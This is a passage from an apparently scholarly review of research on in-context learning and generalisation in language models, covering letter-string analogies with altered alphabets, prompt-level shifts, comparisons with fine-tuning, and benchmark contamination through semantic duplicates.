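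GPT-3 did better than the students overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76. If the students had solved half of the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. Most of the advantage came from problems that required no generalisation. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.7 across 41 subtypes. GPT-3 did well on problems that went from letters to real-world concepts, such as the one about temperature, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract notion of succession.

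Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such problems might have been in GPT-3's training text. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility during peer review. To create problems less likely to be there, Hodel and West shuffled the whole alphabet and included it in the prompt. They also increased the step from one letter to two, so that a b c d became a b c f. They tested GPT-3 on 50 problems of each type and recruited 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington.

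With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types, while the students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which Hodel and West point out need no letter from outside the string. They take the students' scores to show only that the altered problems are reasonable, and do not treat the gap between GPT-3 and the students as evidence in itself. They note that adults would outperform children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems.

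In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven different alphabets for each number. They wrote 420 problems for each of these levels and 420 for the normal alphabet. Another 40 problems used two alphabets of ten symbols and asked only for a step forward or back. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people recruited online. Across all alphabets, people solved 75.3% of the problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well at every level, while the models did worse with reordered letters and much worse still with symbols.

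The mildest permutations of the alphabet can leave a problem's answer unchanged. In Lewis and Mitchell's printed example with two letters exchanged, b and u swap places. The source is a u c d → a u c e and the target is i j k l, so the answer is i j k m, as it would be in the normal alphabet.

A model may also fail an altered problem because it did not understand the alteration. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which introduced this style of testing, supplied the usual safeguard, a comprehension check. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on tasks from deduction to drawing. On most of the altered tasks, the models did worse than on the standard ones but better than chance, so their skills partly transferred. Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by giving the models a fictional alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 was right in 99% to 100% of cases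 for the next letter and 93% to 100% for the previous letter, and it made no mistakes when symbols replaced the letters. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable on previous letters. When two letters were swapped, it was right on only 49% of the pairs that included one of them.

Hodel and West used a looser check. They gave GPT-3 the altered alphabet without the larger step and judged that it could process the change if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. It fell below this threshold on one problem type. A model that has lost up to 70% of its accuracy may well have trouble with the alphabet itself, so this check does not establish what caused the failures.

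### Missing analogy or lost positions?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) proposed that the models could reason by analogy but could not keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list. They argued that to solve the altered problems, a model has to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and language models are known to count badly.

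They tested this on the shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West, using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Of the human participants, 99 solved problems with a step of one and 97 solved those with a step of two. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the human participants' accuracy. The same system solved 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped somewhat, but its accuracy remained clearly below the human level.

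The 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues reports an earlier run and prints one solution in full. The source was q a h v → q a h m and the target was k w b f. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter and found that positions 12, 13, 14, 15 had become 12, 13, 14, 17. It concluded that the last letter moves forward by two, then used a second piece of code to apply this rule to the target, which returned k w b t. GPT-4 made 50 errors on 120 problems in that run, solving 58%. Nine of the errors came from the ten problems that involved extending a string with a step of two. In those nine cases, GPT-4 assumed that the step was one instead of using code to measure it.

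In another test, GPT-4 without code had to name the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, which ranged from two places back to two places forward. It was right 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew this range and guessed would have been right at least 20% of the time. A model that cannot identify the interval in the source pair cannot apply it to the target, even if it can transfer relations that it has identified.

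Counting doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. To find the next letter in a printed alphabet, a model only has to locate the current letter and read the one after it. Lewis and Mitchell's GPT-4 did this almost perfectly, yet its accuracy on the analogies dropped, and the drop was largest for symbols, where every problem involved a single step. Their check measures whether a model can apply a given relation, while the interval test measures whether it can identify the relation between two letters. A letter-string problem requires the model to identify the relation and then apply it. Lewis and Mitchell also cut off each answer at its closing bracket, so the models had no room to write out their working. GPT-4 could therefore be failing to combine two steps that it can partly do separately.

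A second study, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gives further reason to doubt a single cause. It included digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had invented for their original study. A matrix has three rows and three columns of digits that follow a pattern, such as 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank, and the solver has to fill in the blank. The 301 human participants and two GPT models saw either the original matrices, matrices with symbols in place of digits, or matrices with the blank in a random cell:

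| | Original digits | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| **GPT-4** | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. Lewis and Mitchell left out the matrices in which digits increase or decrease, because the symbols have no order, so the remaining patterns depended only on which items were the same or different. This fits the idea that unfamiliar characters cause trouble when the solver also needs to know their order. But moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 33 percentage points. Difficulty with an unfamiliar order cannot explain this drop, because the digits and the kinds of pattern stayed the same. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located a moved blank in all nine cases. The drop might come from a tendency to complete the last cell, since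 a language model normally continues from the end of a text.

The same study, which tested 263 people on letter-string problems, qualifies the claim that people transfer easily. People solved 35.8% of problems that required one generalisation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-3 and 27.1% for GPT-4, and people's accuracy also dropped substantially when such problems used symbols. The contrast between stable human accuracy and brittle model accuracy is therefore clearest on the simplest problems. The title of the published version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), also limits the claim to GPT models.

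Webb and colleagues can fairly reject the claim that GPT-4 lacks analogical reasoning altogether, because it finds the rule once it has the letters' positions. But the positions in a fictional alphabet are information in the prompt, and in-context learning is the use of such information. People picked up the new order from one printed line, while GPT-4 without code mostly did not. Even if the difficulty is with counting, it is still a limit on in-context learning.

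The success with code is also hard to interpret, because once GPT-4 has replaced the letters with their positions, it faces a very common kind of number pattern. Webb and colleagues accept that the code turned unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. They reply that people also solve new problems by mapping them onto ones they know. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code or explained why positions mattered, so it found the translation itself. This method would help the laboratory only if its notation could be translated into something familiar.

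### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson and colleagues brought children into the comparison. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Everyone solved five problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters (near transfer) and in a list of symbols (far transfer). The problems were shorter than in the earlier studies and used three kinds of change, a step forward of one or two places, a step back and repetition. Each model took the test 55 times, with the letters shifted along the alphabet to produce variants. These are the average scores:

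| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| **Children** | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| **GPT-4o** | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| **Llama-3.1 405B** | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| **Claude 3.5** | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children in the familiar Latin alphabet but 19 points lower with symbols. The children's and adults' scores did not differ significantly between alphabets, while every model's scores fell significantly from each alphabet to the next.

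Stevenson and colleagues' preprint describes two follow-up tests that help to locate the problem. In one, the models had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, although its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so passing the comprehension check did not guarantee success on the task, as with GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's study. In the other test, each problem used a single rule. The models could repeat a character in every alphabet, but all four had trouble with symbols when the rule was to step back, or to step forward two places. Repetition doesn't depend on alphabetical order, so, as in the digit matrices, the relation carried over to new material when it did not depend on a new order.

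The errors also differed. The models used the literal rule, such as replacing the last letter with the one from the example, in 5% to 21% of their answers, while children and adults never used it. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a representation of the alphabet in its weights and cannot build one from a list in the prompt. The Greek results complicate this explanation. The models could recite the Greek alphabet when the letters were spelled out (alpha, beta and so on), so Stevenson and colleagues gave them the letters in that form. The order was therefore already in the weights, yet GPT-4o's score dropped by 22 points. The children were unfamiliar with Greek letters and had to rely on the list on the screen, but their score did not drop.

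Some features of the test may have affected the models' scores. Answers were limited to ten tokens, which left no room for written working and might barely fit four spelled-out Greek names. The models also saw their own earlier answers, right or wrong, as part of the conversation. This generally helped, but Gemma and Llama did better on symbols without it. The symbol list that Stevenson and colleagues print does not match their answer key. It has a question mark between `{` and `=` that the expected answers skip, and it lacks a closing bracket that one answer needs. Three of the five symbol problems depend on this part of the list. The mismatch is probably a misprint, since adults could hardly have scored 89% using the wrong list.

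### Newer models

All these letter-string results come from models released between 2022 and 2024, nearly all of which had to answer immediately, so they are out of date as measurements of what AI systems can do. Lewis and Mitchell left models trained to reason step by step for future work, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, still bases its account of letter strings on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the models failed mainly because they lost track of letters' positions, reasoning models should do much better, because they can write down each position before they answer. GPT-4 improved only modestly with written reasoning, which is a reason for caution about this prediction, but it was not trained to reason at length.

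*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) later tested two small open models, Qwen 3-4B and a Gemma model, on letter-string problems in the normal alphabet. With two examples in the prompt, both largely solved the problems that required a step forward in the alphabet. Steps back were harder. On these, the Gemma model got the changed letter right in only 23.6% of cases, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Presumably the alphabet appears forwards far more often than backwards in training text. If so, how well a model applies a relation depends on how often that relation appeared in training, even when the material is very familiar.

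Musker and colleagues, in a study revised in 2025, tested transfer between less similar kinds of material, without using an unfamiliar order. One problem pairs "horse" and "cat" with `* * * *`, "ant" with `! ! ! ! ! !` and "chicken" with `! !`, and asks for "human". The number of characters is the number of legs and the asterisk marks a mammal, so the answer is `* *`. Copying from the most similar animal, another mammal, would give four asterisks. On these problems, the best model matched people in every condition. In a companion set, words such as "square" and "rectangle" are paired with upper-case and lower-case letters. Because the letters alone can suggest the answer, they included a control without the words. On this set, the models were more sensitive than people to the order of the lines and to irrelevant lines. So these models could transfer a rule from word meanings to rows of symbols,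 though not as robustly as people.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a less favourable result for far analogy. Its puzzles require a solver to map real objects or physical phenomena onto changes in an abstract grid. People solved them reliably, while a range of language models did clearly worse. As with the fictional alphabets, a low score could come from difficulty with the format as well as with the analogy.

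Retesting current models on the letter-string problems would require new alphabets, because the problem sets from this dispute are now online and may be in later training data. Webb and colleagues already had this problem in 2024, because the GPT-4 version they tested had training data up to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems. They made a new shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it as on the published problems.

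## Experiments in which the question differs from the examples in the prompt

In the letter-string experiments, a model could fail just because it had trouble with an altered alphabet. Researchers can also make the query differ from the examples in one chosen respect, the prompt-level shift in the bottom row of the earlier two-by-two table. Because they write both the examples and the query, they can state the shift exactly even when the training data are secret. If one candidate rule produces the model's answers and another does not, the answers are evidence that the model isn't using the second rule, regardless of where it got the first.

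### Examples that fit two rules

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, asked models to turn statements into yes/no questions. The prompts contained examples like this one:

```
The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn.
→ Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?
```

Two rules produce this question. English grammar moves the main auxiliary, the helping verb of the main clause, to the front. A shortcut is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The example has only one auxiliary, so the rules agree. They disagree when the statement has two:

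```
My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks.
Grammar:  Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?
Shortcut: Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?
```

The grammatical rule and the shortcut both give the right answer for every example in the prompt and every query in a control set. For the shifted queries, only the grammatical rule does. A model that follows the grammatical rule therefore scores 100% on both sets of queries, while one that relies only on the shortcut scores 100% on the control set and 0% on the shifted queries. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, works in the same way. In each example, the nouns are either all singular or all plural, so a model can get the right answer by making the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. In the query "The yak upon my ravens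 entertained her zebras", only agreement with the subject, "yak", gives "entertains".

The ten models, now several generations old, came from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. Each saw up to eight examples. All except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on the control sets, but their accuracy on the shifted queries varied widely. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) did better than PaLM (540 billion) and, on the question task, better than Llama 2 (70 billion).

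Mueller and colleagues think that the amount of program code in the training data mattered more. They estimate that code made up about 20% of the training data for CodeLlama and code-davinci-002, and 4% to 5% for Llama 2 and PaLM. Code-davinci-002 did best among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Code contains many nested structures, so training on it might help a model track which verb belongs to which noun. But comparing CodeLlama with Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of code, because the CodeLlama version was also trained to follow instructions and the Llama 2 model was compressed to fit on one processor. The training data figures for the GPT models are estimates by outsiders.

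Most errors on the question task followed a third rule, which was to move the auxiliary without a "not". In the zebra sentence, this gives the same wrong first word as the shortcut. In "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak", it gives the right first word, "has", so a model can get some shifted queries right without using the grammar. Half of the verbs in the examples were negative, so the examples contradicted this rule. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models followed it because questions begin with "has" more often than with "hasn't", in which case a pattern learned in training overrode the examples in the prompt.

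The shortcut, by contrast, fits every example and is wrong only because it is not the rule English speakers use. Similarly, "nine times the second digit plus the first" fitted the earlier examples of reversing and subtracting but was not the intended rule. High accuracy on the shifted queries therefore shows that a model applies the English rule rather than the shortcut, which is unsurprising for a model trained on a vast amount of English.

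### A shortcut in natural language inference

Mueller and colleagues also used HANS, a test set for natural language inference in which the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise. For example, "The actor near the doctor danced" does not entail "The doctor danced", although the first sentence contains the second. A model that treats shared wording as entailment answers "yes" to every pair, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is "no". The eight examples in the prompt came from MNLI, a general inference dataset.

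They ran the test with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include intermediate steps and the model writes its own steps before it answers. Here the steps described the grammar of the two sentences. These are the percentages correct for six of the ten models:

| | "Yes" pairs, no steps | "No" pairs, no steps | "Yes" pairs, with steps | "No" pairs, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
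| **GPT-3 (text-davinci-001)** | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| **GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002)** | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| **GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002)** | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| **GPT-4** | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| **Flan-PaLM** | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| **CodeLlama** | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Code in the training data gave no clear advantage on this test. GPT-4's accuracy on the "no" pairs varied widely with the type of overlap. It got 94% right when the hypothesis only rearranged words from the premise, as in "The actor was paid by the doctor" and "The actor paid the doctor". It got 48% right when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in the sentence about dancing.

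Written steps lowered the score on the "no" pairs for eight of the ten models, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that they can make models rely more on the shortcut. However, because every HANS pair has the overlap, the results can't show whether the steps increased reliance on the shortcut or a general tendency to answer "yes". GPT-3 with written steps answered "yes" to nearly everything, and it might have done the same on pairs with no words in common. It is easier to tell which rule a model follows in the question task, because each rule moves a particular word.

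### Queries at increasing distances

Each of these tests uses only one kind of shifted query, so neither measures how accuracy changes as the shift grows. A much larger experiment in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) varied the size of the shift in steps. It used nine tasks from the theory of formal languages, which studies sets of strings defined by exact rules. Eight of the tasks have yes-or-no answers. For example, the model has to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros, whether a string contains the pattern "abcabb", whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed, or whether a path through a maze is valid. In the ninth task, the model adds up the balance of a vending machine.

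A small random program generates the strings for each task. The examples come from a distribution P and the queries from a distribution Q, and the distance between them is the largest difference in probability:

δ = max |P − Q|

It took the values 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and their prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. To detect memorised answers, de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%.

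Average accuracy fell with distance for every main prompting style:

| Prompt | Contents besides any examples | Change in accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples only** | Nothing | −0.4 |
| **Description** | The task in words | −0.5 |
| **Direct encoding** | The task in words and its formal rules | −0.5 |
| **Optimised prompt** | Instructions that the model has revised itself | −0.5 |
| **Chain of thought** | A scheme for writing intermediate steps | −1.4 |

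These slopes appear to be in percentage points per step from one distance to the next, judging by the standard deviations printed beside them. If so, chain-of-thought prompts lost about 6 points between the nearest and the farthest queries, while prompts with only examples lost less than 2. GPT-4o with chain of thought lost the most, about 11 points. Yet chain of thought also had the best average score on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter attributes the larger loss to written steps tying the model more closely to the examples it has seen. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found that written steps on the question task tended to raise accuracy on the control sentences but not on the shifted ones.

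The losses in this experiment are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, in most tasks the strings also got longer with distance. In the reversal task, which had the largest loss, their average length rose from 86 to 567 characters, and a model may make mistakes on a long string even if it is applying the right rule. Counting zeros is a cleaner test because its strings stayed at 17 or 18 characters. Second, answers in the wrong format counted as errors. When de Wynter left them out, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts to distance became hard to see. Some of the loss therefore came from wrongly formatted answers, which are weak evidence of which rule the model was using.

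More examples helped in all these styles, and the best averages mostly came with 50 or 100 of them. Examples could also make up for a missing description. When De Wynter replaced the description with random words, the models still did about as well on several tasks if they had enough examples, including counting zeros, where they scored 80%. Another test suggests that the examples were not always needed either. GPT-4o received examples that all had the same label, which cannot show what separates "yes" from "no". With a written description, its average accuracy was 63%, the same as with ordinary examples, so it must have relied on the description or on what it already knew.

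These models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which always write long intermediate steps. He expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but still be sensitive to distance.

### A strict definition of learning

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. This depends on a definition adapted from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, arrive at a rule with a low error rate. In the standard version, the test cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and the guarantee has to hold whatever that distribution is. De Wynter lets the two distributions differ. A learner f has learned the task if

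Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − γ

for every test set E from any distribution Q over the same inputs, where ε and γ are small tolerances. For in-context learning, the condition must also hold for any wording of the prompt.

This requires much more than Valiant's framework does, although De Wynter describes it as a rewording that leaves the framework unchanged. Suppose every example string starts with 0. The rules "even number of zeros" and "even number of zeros if the string starts with 0, odd number otherwise" then both fit the examples. If every query starts with 1, the two rules give opposite answers on every query, and no learner can tell from the examples which is right. De Wynter's conventional baselines, such as decision trees, also got worse with distance on every task where he tested them except counting zeros, so sensitivity to distance is not peculiar to in-context learning.

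The definition also leaves out where the rule came from. A program with the rule for counting zeros built in would satisfy it before seeing any examples. So would a language model that learned the rule in pretraining and recognises it in the prompt. Several of de Wynter's tasks are standard problems in computer science, so a model could plausibly have learned their rules this way. He used odd symbols such as "gfx" and "ltintprk" in the reversal task, but these make only the strings unfamiliar, not the rule. He also tested a version of the Qwen 2 model with random weights and no training, which produced gibberish and scored zero on all five tasks he tried. The model therefore needs its training, but it may need it only to read the prompt and produce an answer.

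### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Another way to find out what the prompt contributes is to compare it with fine-tuning on the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put a set of facts in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked it questions that required reversing a fact or combining it with another. For example, "femp are more dangerous than glon" implies that glon are less dangerous than femp, while "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp.

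The nonsense words stop the model from answering from memory. A correct answer to whether mammals include dogs wouldn't show that a model had used the prompt, because any language model already associates the two. When "gruds" replaces "dogs" and "abmes" replaces "mammals", the model has to get the relation from the facts supplied. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Gemini without those facts. It scored near chance on the simple reversals and syllogisms, so it could not get the answers from earlier knowledge or the wording of the questions. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA doesn't rule out these sources, and the model reached most of that score without examples.

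The gap was largest on a set of invented celebrities, which had made-up names in place of nonsense words. During fine-tuning the model saw each of these names followed by a description, and in the test it had to choose the name that matched a description. Gemini was nearly always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but after fine-tuning its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. The training data included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names. So the gap reflects a strong preference for the wrong names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

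The gap was smaller on the other tests. In-context learning had a noticeable but weaker advantage on the nonsense comparisons, and a large one on syllogisms, where fine-tuning still beat chance. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Having the facts in the prompt clearly helped with reversals and syllogisms. It made very little difference when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

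In-context accuracy dropped when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, so tests that use nonsense words may underestimate what a model can do with more natural material. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents used for fine-tuning, because the model handled long prompts poorly. The main results also come from only one model.

Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the facts in context, had it write out reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set could do much better than fine-tuning on the facts alone, and it often beat in-context learning. The weights could evidently support the right answers, but training on the bare facts was not enough to produce them.

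Most of the comparisons behind earlier claims that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning used models of very different sizes, as Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They compared a very large model that learned in context, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, with a small fine-tuned one, such as RoBERTa with 350 million. The difference in size alone could explain the result, so Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods on the same OPT models, a family from Meta with 125 million to 30 billion weights. Both methods used 16 examples from ordinary inference datasets, and the shifted test was the part of HANS in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise.

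With examples from the dataset RTE, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on the shifted test by 12 percentage points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 at 13 billion, but in-context learning was 2 points ahead at 30 billion. With examples from MNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and by 8 at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion. Comparing models of different sizes gives the older conclusion that in-context learning does better. On RTE, the largest model learning in context beat the smallest fine-tuned model by 11 points.

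But in-context learning hardly worked in most of these models. With MNLI examples, most did about as well on the shifted test as they would have by always giving the more common answer, and even the largest did well in only four of ten runs. The result corrects the earlier comparisons, but it is weak evidence about models that are good at in-context learning.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the same model for both methods, so Mosbach and colleagues' objection does not apply to their study. The two studies can both be right, because they test different things and neither method generalises better in every case. In Mosbach and colleagues' study, a model learns to classify sentence pairs and is tested on pairs where a shortcut fails. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, it learns facts and has to draw conclusions from them.

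### A new answer from a familiar rule

Lampinen and colleagues' chance-level baselines show that the model needed the facts in the prompt, but not that it needed the prompt to learn how to reverse a comparison or complete a syllogism. The prompt about adding five has the same limitation. Given only "40 →", a model would score close to zero because nothing indicates that the answer should be 45, even though adding five is entirely familiar. A low score without the examples shows that they identified which rule to apply, but the model may have learned the rule in training.

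Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) make the same distinction in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They also use a PAC framework, but theirs includes pretraining. Like Xie and colleagues, they treat the pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can pick up one of those tasks from a limited number of examples, even when the prompt looks very different from the training text. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. The prompt can therefore differ greatly in form from the pretraining text even when its task is one of those in the mixture.

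Mueller and colleagues' rule for forming questions is not new to a model trained on English, and they could not rule out that the test sentences were in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues ran one preliminary test that comes closer to a new rule. They invented a procedure called "derivatoids", which transforms expressions in a way that resembles taking a derivative, and tested combinations of its steps that the model had not seen. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. But because the procedure resembles calculus, the model may have adapted a procedure it already knew.

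The laboratory could still use Mueller and colleagues' design. It could write examples that fit two readings of its notation, then ask a question whose answer depends on the reading. The model's answer would show which reading it had used, which the laboratory needs to know before relying on the model. The laboratory would have to search the training text to find out whether it contained a similar notation.

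## Evidence from training corpora: what the model had already seen

Searching the training text for a similar notation requires access to that text and a decision about what counts as similar. Take the earlier prompt about reversing a number's digits and subtracting its original last digit: 52 → 23, 71 → 16, 84 → 44, 63 → ?. Training text could resemble it more or less closely, and each degree of closeness would explain a correct answer of 33 differently:

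| Exposure | What the training text contains | What it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim copy** | The same prompt, followed by 33 | The model can recall the answer without using the rule |
| **Semantic duplicate** | "Write 63 backwards and take away the digit it used to end in", with a solution | The model has learned to solve this problem and has to recognise it |
| **Other items of the task** | The same rule applied to other numbers | The model has learned the rule and has to pick it out from the examples |
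| **Same format** | Number pairs joined by arrows, with other rules | The model knows that it should find a rule and complete the last line |
| **Loosely related text** | An article about number puzzles | The model is familiar with digits and subtraction |

The term "semantic duplicate" comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). A semantic duplicate of a test item is a training item that is worded differently but teaches enough to solve the test item. When one rule underlies every item in a task, semantic duplicates are hard to tell apart from the other items, since anyone who has learned to solve 84 can solve 63. They are easier to tell apart in a benchmark where each item poses its own problem.

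### Searching an open corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data, for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (long murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later fine-tuning stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

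The search had two steps. First, a separate network turned every text into an embedding, and the similarity of two texts with embeddings a and b was the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Texts on the same topic can score highly without posing the same problem, so the second step used language models as judges. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, Gemini 3 Flash read 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash had marked as duplicates. In one such pair, the MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training item does this with a function that calls itself on each inner list, while the benchmark's solution uses a stack and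 different variable names.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles appeared there word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. MuSR had no semantic or exact duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard the MBPP and CodeForces figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining text and the first judge missed some hand-labelled duplicates. But the CodeForces figure could be too high for two reasons. The judges also accepted training items that supplied the main insight for a problem, which is less than the definition requires. And each problem had 500 candidates, so if the judges wrongly accepted just one unrelated candidate in 500, about 63% of problems would have at least one false duplicate. The first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the hand-labelled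 non-duplicates, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second judge. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of its sampled candidates were duplicates.

### Why filters miss duplicates

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data, a step called decontamination. The standard filters look for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter, GPT-4's, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Such filters can miss duplicates because two programs that do the same thing, such as flattening a list, may have no long string in common.

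Some developers now also compare meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items that looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. For a benchmark of cipher puzzles, the check compared each puzzle's rules as well as its question. The tasks and test items form about five million possible pairs, which is manageable, but the same comparison would take far more computation for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

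### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates in the training data does not establish that they raised Olmo 3's scores. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, MBPP and ZebraLogic in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves. For MuSR, they kept the logical skeleton of each mystery and generated a new story around it. Other runs used exact copies of the items, or the most similar texts in the corpus that were not duplicates. These are the percentages correct, with "seen" for the half used in fine-tuning:

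| | Before | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen | Duplicates: seen | Duplicates: unseen | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| **MBPP** | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 22.9 |

Duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on MuSR, by 7 to 9 points on MBPP and hardly at all on ZebraLogic. On ZebraLogic, a heavier rewording lowered accuracy to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

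Fine-tuning improved performance on the unseen half of MuSR as much as on the seen half. The fine-tuning data contained other items from the same task but no duplicates of the unseen mysteries. Practice on the task is therefore enough to explain the whole gain, and duplicates added no measurable benefit.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it reaches unseen items of the benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. Their control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before fine-tuning and about the same afterwards. Random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, another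 programming benchmark, where duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%.

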